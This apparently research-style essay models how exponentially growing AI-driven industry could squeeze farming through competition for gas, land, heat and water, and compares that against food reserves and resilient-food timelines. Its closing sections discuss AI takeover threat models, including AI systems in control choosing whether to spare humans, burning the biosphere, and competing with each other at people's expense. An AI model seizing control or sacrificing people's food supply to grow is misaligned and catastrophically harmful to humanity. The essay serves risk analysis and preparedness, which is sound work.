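| All desert and other barren land | 28 | 1,120 | 5.9 |
| All land | 149 | 6,000 | 8.3 |

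The 45% is roughly the share of crop calories that people don't eat directly. If governments diverted those crops to people, the world could lose about that much cropland before most people ran short of food. If governments did nothing, the poor would go hungry much earlier.

The counts are probably somewhat low. According to the Energy Institute's review, the world wastes about two-thirds of its energy supply as heat, so an electric economy could do the same work with perhaps a third as much energy. That would add as many as 1.6 doublings. Solar farms also cover little land today. Solar power supplied 8.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, or about 0.3 TW. If none of it were on roofs, at a typical 8 watts per square metre including the gaps between rows, it would take up 40,000 square kilometres, or 0.25% of cropland. At the same spacing, panels would cover a tenth of cropland after 5.3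 doublings from today's area.

The bigger uncertainty is where machines would put the panels. If they used only barren land, industry could grow almost sixtyfold without taking any farmland. But farmland is attractive because it is flat, already cleared, and close to roads and power lines. Sending power long distances would also slow industry's growth. In Binder's design, a solar system with batteries generates as much energy as was used to build it in about 5 days if the power travels 100 kilometres, 10 days at 1,000 kilometres and 28 days at 3,000. Machines could avoid this delay by building their factories in the desert too. People who wanted to protect farming could insist on that, with little loss to industry.

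The effect on harvests also depends on the type of panel. Today's panels stand on frames, so sheep can graze and some crops can grow between and beneath them. Binder's panel is a thin film that machines would roll out and staple to the ground. Like the plastic sheets some farmers use to suppress weeds, it would stop anything from growing underneath.

A solar-powered industry would cover all the farmland long before it overheated the planet. Zhu and Zhu call solar power thermally safe because it only redirects heat that already arrives. Balbi and Lingam disagree, because panels are darker than most ground and absorb sunlight that the Earth would have reflected. They calculate that even perfect panels would add up to 30% as much heat as a fossil or nuclear source of the same power. On cropland, panels might absorb an extra 20–30 watts per square metre. Covering all cropland would leave no fields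 to farm, but it would add only 0.6–0.9 watts per square metre averaged over the whole planet, less than a quarter of the effect of doubled carbon dioxide.

### Why competition for gas could hurt farmers first

Heat and land become a problem only after industry has grown a great deal. Competition for supplies can start much earlier, because farmers and industry would buy from the same limited output, and a small shortage can raise prices sharply.

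The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. That is an average of 0.047 TW, about a quarter of one percent of all energy use, and only part of it was for AI. Data centres' power use would have to double more than 15 times to match the heating from doubled carbon dioxide. But it has been growing quickly, and the Energy Institute lists data centres among the new drivers of electricity demand, which rose 3% in 2025.

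Natural gas is the most likely point of conflict between industry and farming. Factories make most nitrogen fertiliser from it, and roughly half the world's people depend on food grown with that fertiliser. Ammonia plants use about 4% of the world's gas. A machine industry at the very beginning of its growth, using 1% of the world's energy and getting all of it from gas, would need about the same amount. After another 1.3 doublings, it would need a tenth of the world's gas.

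Europe's experience in 2022 suggests that losing a tenth of the world's gas supply would be more than enough to cause trouble. Russia cut its pipeline deliveries to the European Union that year by about 80 billion cubic metres, or some 2% of world gas use. In August the price of gas in Europe rose to more than ten times its usual level, and producers stopped or slowed about 70% of the region's ammonia capacity. Harvests held up, partly because Europe could import fertiliser made with cheaper gas elsewhere, which no country could do in a worldwide shortage. India, which has a large fertiliser industry, imports about half of its gas, so it would be among the first countries affected.

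The effect might well be temporary. Gas producers would drill more wells if prices stayed high, and automated industry could help them. Fertiliser makers could also use hydrogen made with electricity. Because people will pay almost anything for food, farmers in rich countries could keep buying fertiliser at several times today's price. Poor farmers would cut back first. Market prices would not protect anyone if machines took gas without paying for it.

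This channel can also do only limited damage by itself. García Martínez and colleagues' figures imply that even if farmers lost all their fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, they would still harvest between a little over half and two-thirds of today's staple crops.

Water is a smaller concern worldwide. A power station with cooling towers evaporates about 2 litres for each kilowatt-hour it generates. Stations generating a terawatt year-round, more than a quarter of today's electricity, would evaporate about 18 cubic kilometres a year, a little over 1% of what irrigated crops use. In a dry river basin, though, a few large plants could take water that many farms use. Industry can avoid this by building on the coast or cooling with air, which costs somewhat more.

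### Which thresholds the machines could avoid

The table compares the four channels for an industry that starts at 1% of today's energy use.

| Harmful scale | Doublings | What the count assumes |
|---|---|---|
| New demand for a tenth of the world's gas | 1.3 | Industry runs on gas and supply doesn't grow |
| Panels on a tenth of cropland | 8.4 | All panels go on cropland |
| Panels on 45% of cropland | 10.6 | All panels go on cropland |
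| Carbon dioxide and heat equal to doubled carbon dioxide | 12.0 | Industry burns only fossil fuels and doubles every year |
| Waste heat alone equal to doubled carbon dioxide | 13.4 | Power comes from sources other than sunlight, wind and water |

Only the waste heat result is firm physics, and it holds for any technology that releases energy on Earth. In a master's thesis on the subject, Steiglechner points out that carbon-free sources such as fusion could make the problem larger by allowing energy use to keep growing. Greater efficiency would only delay the problem. If machines did the same work with a tenth of the energy, industrial output could double 3.3 more times before producing the same amount of waste heat.

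The calculations for gas, land and emissions depend on the choices machines make. An industry that ran on desert solar power could avoid all three harms for nearly six doublings from today's energy use, while one that took the cheapest gas and the nearest fields could hurt farmers within two or three doublings of its start. The harms would also combine, so a world that lost a tenth of its cropland and a tenth of its yields would harvest 19% less.

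Shulman expects the heat limit to eventually push industry into space, where he estimates there is about 2 billion times as much sunlight and room to shed heat. Zhu and Zhu warn that this would be difficult, because a vacuum insulates well and orbiting data centres would need radiators covering several square kilometres. Rockets also release heat and exhaust, so a large move into orbit would at first add to the warming. The move would help farmers only if it began several doublings before the limit.

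## The timelines compared

If automated industry doubled every year and harvest losses grew at the same rate, losses would rise from a tenth of the harvest to all of it in 40 months. With no response, the world's food stores would run out about 26 months into that period. If governments started building resilient food production at the start of it, the stores could last about 45 months. Almost none of the new food would arrive before the stores ran out if industry doubled every month, but nearly all of it would if industry doubled every three years.

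### Ramp-up times, reserves and growth rates

The table gathers the estimates that go into the comparison. The dates for foods count from the decision to build.

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Sugar from converted mills and ethanol plants | First output in month 5; about 18% of the world's calories after a year |
| Seaweed eaten by people | About 15% of calories within 9–14 months |
| Methane protein, 2022 estimate | First output in month 7; all protein in 2.5–4.5 years |
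| Methane protein, suppliers' delivery times | First plants at full output in 22–29 months |
| Hydrogen protein | All protein in 3–10 years |
| Leaf protein | Factories for all protein within 2 years, if farmers can plant enough |
| World food reserves | 6–7.5 months of rationed eating |
| Fully automated economy | Doubles in about 12 months, or 20 if it reinvests half its output |
| Changeover from today's economy | First doubling takes about 4.3 years |
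| Robot production today | Doubles in about 3 years |

Food stocks vary widely between countries. Richards used FAO data for 2021 to estimate how long the ten most populous countries could live on stored food alone. Nigeria had enough for 3 months, and India, Pakistan and Bangladesh each had enough for 4. The United States had enough for 18 months, China for 20 and Indonesia for 21. These figures are underestimates because FAO counts stocks of each crop just before its harvest. Richards's more detailed data for the United States give 21 to 22 months.

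The evidence for monthly doubling is weak. According to *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, factories usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought have discussed the case for weekly doublings and how natural resources would limit them. But American manufacturers would need about two years to produce output worth as much as their own buildings and equipment. Monthly doubling is therefore best treated as a stress test.

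### A harvest that shrinks as industry grows

The model assumes that the share of the harvest lost is proportional to the size of industry, as it would be if every new solar farm took the same area of cropland. If D is the doubling time in months and t is the number of months since the loss reached a tenth, the share lost is

L(t) = 0.1 × 2^(t/D)

If an undamaged harvest just meets people's needs, the missing food adds up to

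M(t) = (D / ln 2) × (L(t) − 0.1)

in months of eating. Going from a 10% loss to a 50% loss takes 2.3 doublings (log₂ 5), and losing everything takes 3.3 (log₂ 10).

| | Industry doubles monthly | Doubles yearly | Doubles every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the harvest lost after | 10 weeks | 28 months | 7 years |
| Missing food by then (months of eating) | 0.6 | 7 | 21 |
| Whole harvest lost after | 14 weeks | 40 months | 10 years |
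| Missing food by then (months of eating) | 1.3 | 16 | 47 |

With yearly doubling, the loss is 20% after one year, 40% after two and 80% after three. More than half of the food lost over 40 months is lost in the last 12, so a country coping at month 28 could still starve by month 40.

Real losses would be less regular. Machines might take the flattest and best-connected fields first, so the damage would come earlier than the curve shows. Heat would do little harm at first and then a great deal.

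### Which foods would arrive in time

Together, the estimates give a rough timeline for the world's new food. None arrives until month 5. Sugar and seaweed then grow to supply a third of calories by month 14. Protein factories bring the total to about half by month 42, when they meet all of the world's protein need and so supply nearly a fifth of its calories. Apart from the lower figure for sugar, this timeline assumes the published dates are right.

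The table shows when six months of stores would run out, counting from a 10% loss.

| Response | Industry doubles monthly | Doubles yearly | Doubles every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 8 | Month 26 | Month 40 |
| New food, ordered at a 10% loss | Month 8 | Month 45 | After month 100 |
| New food, a year later than that | Month 8 | Month 33 | After month 100 |
| No new food, but feed and fuel crops go to people | Month 9 | Month 40 | After month 100 |

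With monthly doubling, the converted mills would have been running for three months when the stores ran out, and their sugar would have extended the food supply by less than a week. Only food plants that already existed would make a difference. The United States might be an exception, since its 22 months of stores would last until about month 24. Under Richards's fastest schedule, a repeat plant opens after 22.4 months, but hundreds of plants would all have to meet that schedule.

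With yearly doubling, sugar and seaweed would arrive well before the stores ran out, but protein plants might not. They would start in month 7 on the 2022 estimate, but with the suppliers' delivery times they would reach full output between months 22 and 29, when 36–53% of the harvest would be gone. Hydrogen protein would mostly come too late. Leaf factories could open by month 24 if machines had left enough pasture to supply them. Without new food, a country with 4 months of stores and no imports would run out in month 21, so it could use sugar or seaweed, but protein plants on the slower schedule would not be ready in time.

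With a doubling every three years, new food would overtake the losses in about month 8 and stay ahead for about seven years. After that, producers would have to keep expanding. The 2022 methane study estimates that protein plants alone, on the limited budget it assumes, could supply all the world's calories after 10 years, which is also when the last of the harvest would disappear. Sugar and seaweed would add some margin.

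The most effective response in the yearly case is to give people the crops they don't now eat directly, which needs no new factories. People directly eat only about 55% of the world's crop calories. If governments gave them the rest, there would be no shortage until 45% of the harvest had gone, in month 26, and six months of stores would then last until about month 40. Governments could also store the surplus during those 26 months, which on these rough figures would come to as much as ten months of food. Together with new food arriving on the published dates, it could feed people for about seven years. Storing the surplus would require far more silos, because it would be about 1,500 million tonnes of grain, more than FAO's record for world stocks. People would also have to give up most grain-fed meat and crop-based fuel while harvests were only a tenth below normal.

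### Whether anyone acts on the warning

If the loss doubles every year, each year of delay in ordering new food makes stores run out about a year earlier. Stores would run out around month 57 if governments acted when the loss was 5%, month 45 if they waited for 10%, and month 33 if they waited for 20%.

A 5% loss in the world's harvest would be hard to recognise, because weather alone changes the harvest by a few percent from year to year. Farmers also raise yields slightly in most years, which would hide a smaller loss. The growth of industry would be a much earlier sign. An industry that started at 1% of today's energy use and put all its solar panels on cropland would need 8.4 doublings to cover a tenth of it. Counting the panels would give years of notice if the industry doubled every year, but only about eight months if it doubled every month. Competition for natural gas could hurt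 farmers after only 1 or 2 doublings, and people could easily mistake the effect for an ordinary price rise.

Richards also notes that a warning would help the United States most in September, because people could start rationing and still harvest the maize and soybeans. A three-month warning in March would add much less. He cautions that a threat people can detect may already be reducing harvests.

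Rations could start below 2,100 kcal a day. Richards expects that many Americans could eat much less than that for a while by living partly on body fat, which might stretch food reserves substantially. This would help least in the countries with the smallest reserves, where more people are already thin.

García Martínez and colleagues propose national plans and task forces for extreme food failures, along with trials of rapid deployment. A plan for a slow decline, unlike one for nuclear war, would need a trigger, such as a specified fall in world food stocks or loss of cropland, and someone with the authority to act on it while food was still cheap.

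### Robots that build food factories

Automation could also speed up the scaling of resilient foods. Binder points out that the machines, materials and energy used to build factories could also build homes. If an automated economy reinvested half of its output, the goods and services reaching people would double every 20 months, the same rate as industry.

Money would stop being the main constraint. At Synonym's price, the roughly 18,000 plants needed to feed the world entirely on microbial protein would cost about $13.5 trillion, or an eighth of current annual world output. After output had doubled six times, the same plants would cost about 1/500 of it. The estimate of 2.5–4.5 years for full protein supply is based on a limited budget. That limit would no longer apply, provided that people still owned or controlled enough of the output to pay for the plants.

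Saving time on each site would be harder, because faster construction alone does little to shorten Richards's schedule for a first plant. AI engineers might shorten the design work, and robot crews could work around the clock. If automation cut the emergency schedule for a first plant from 29 months to about 14, the plant would reach full output when 23% of the harvest was gone instead of 53%. Nobody has shown that gas fermentation plants can be built that quickly.

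The war cases that Denain and Rivière studied suggest that simple products can be scaled up fastest. Ukrainian makers of small attack drones went from artisan workshops to producing over 2 million units a year, while the United States took four years to build its synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Seaweed farms, which are made of rope and buoys, are more like the drones, and protein plants are more like the rubber industry.

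Robots could also relieve the shortage of seaweed workers. Denain and Rivière think factories could plausibly be making at most ten million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Working day and night, that many robots could do more work than the 16 million people needed to farm a tenth of the world's calories as seaweed by hand, though they might find it hard to handle wet rope from small boats. The seaweed would still need about six months to grow a thousandfold.

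### Competition for builders, gas, wood and sea

All of the food estimates assume that planners can get the materials they ask for, but early in an industrial boom they might not. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Food plants need the same machinery and workers. According to Richards, building enough plants to feed the United States would cost about half of what the country's non-residential builders earn in a year.

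The boom would have some helpful effects. Binder thinks higher prices would bring idle factories back into use, and some of those could make dryers or steel tanks. A government could also reserve capacity for food, as the United States did for weapons in 1942, but food planners would have to persuade it to do so before most people were hungry.

Food producers and the industry would next compete for natural gas. Making all of the world's protein from methane would use 12.5–25% of its natural gas. An industry that started at 1% of today's energy use and ran entirely on gas would need that much after about 2 or 3 doublings, well before it could have covered a tenth of the cropland with solar panels. If the industry got the gas, food producers could use hydrogen instead, but making the same amount of protein that way would take 30–48% of the world's present electricity.

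Wood would be safer unless AI-driven industry used the forests. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Nate Soares argues that a wholly indifferent AI would burn living things for energy as well as harvesting sunlight, because it could do both. He recalls, without checking, that a square metre of biosphere holds about ten times the energy that falls on it as sunlight in a day, which is roughly right. The world's 900 billion tonnes of dry plant matter hold enough energy to run today's economy for about 27 years, but an industry large enough to cover all cropland with panels would use it up in about ten months. Burning the forests would therefore gain such an industry little, but it would stop people from making sugar from wood.

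Of the published estimates, the one for seaweed applies least well to industrial damage. The farms that Jehn and colleagues simulated gained nutrients because the ocean had cooled. Industrial heat and greenhouse gases would instead warm the surface water, which would then mix less with the water below and receive fewer nutrients. About 3°C of warming would also make much of the tropical ocean too hot for the species they modelled. Growers could move towards the poles or switch species, but the estimate of 9 to 14 months to scale up would no longer apply.

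### Whether the damage stops

In the yearly case, the outcome depends most on whether industry stops growing at the expense of farms. If losses halted at 50% of the harvest in month 28, resilient foods arriving on the published dates would fill nearly all of the gap immediately and the rest within a year. Food stores would never fall below five months' supply.

If the same food came a year late, the stores would run out around month 37. But by then the remaining harvest and the new food would meet about 91% of people's needs, or 1,900 kcal per person a day. If this food were shared evenly, people would go hungry but relatively few would die.

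If crop losses reached 100%, scaling up resilient foods on the published timelines would no longer be enough. The new foods would supply about half of the food needed, and food stores would run out about five months after the last harvest. By then, the new foods would also have lost some of their inputs, including straw, pasture and probably gas. Some damage would keep growing even after industry stopped, because the oceans delay part of the warming by several years.

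### What the writers expect

Critch and Tsimerman's story ends with most of the remaining people dying within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture. If every farm stopped at once, food stores would last only months. The longer timeline makes sense if some people kept growing food on their own land, or if rich countries held most of the grain. The people in the story protest, but they have no economic or political power, so nobody can order a food factory.

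In the notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt also expects industrial expansion to kill people by default if the AI systems in control have no reason to spare them. His best guess is that sparing them would delay the expansion by less than a month, and he thinks a delay of under a year is very likely. Preserving the whole Earth would delay it somewhat longer. He puts the chance that AI systems would have at least a slight motive to spare people at perhaps 85%, and the chance that such a motive would not be enough at about 20%.

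Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, gives a similar figure in a comment on Soares's post. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow the fastest possible growth by "more like a month than a year". He thinks climate damage from the by-products of rapid industry is a more likely danger than machines enclosing the sun.

A rough calculation for food alone supports them. Richards's figures for the United States imply that feeding 8 billion people on gas-grown microbes would take about 5 TW, including nearly as much natural gas as the world now burns. An industry with panels on a tenth of all cropland would collect 64 TW. If it doubled every year, giving up 5 TW would delay its growth by about six weeks. Once panels covered all cropland, the delay would be about four days. This calculation leaves out what protecting the climate would require, and it assumes that the machines build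 the food plants before stored food runs out. They would have to start building while industry was still small and the delay was longest.

Even a six-week delay could matter to AI systems competing with each other. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful systems is the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover, because a small lead could win one side a much larger share of the total. With yearly doubling, a side that fell six weeks behind by feeding everyone would be about 8% smaller than a rival that fed no one.

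John Clark Levin doubts that people would submit passively. He expects them either to defeat the AI or to provoke it into killing them deliberately, and in both cases the food timelines would matter less. His argument fits a sudden takeover better than a slow rise in rents and fertiliser prices, because in a slow rise people would have no obvious enemy.

Michael Vermeer explains the RAND study of extinction risk, which he led, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team tested whether people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out. It found that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because survivors could move as far as the poles, but a few hundred million tonnes of much more potent greenhouse gases could leave nowhere habitable. The team deliberately excluded anything short of extinction, so a famine that killed billions would not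 have counted.

One reply in the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI that had taken control would not need to hurry. Slow industrial growth would normally help food producers, but in this case only if whoever held control let them build.

Food planners assume that industry keeps working and cooperates, so their dates apply to an AI-driven decline only while people can still direct steel, gas and builders towards food. With yearly doubling, people would need that control for at least the first 14 months after losses reached a tenth, and for about three and a half years to finish the protein plants.
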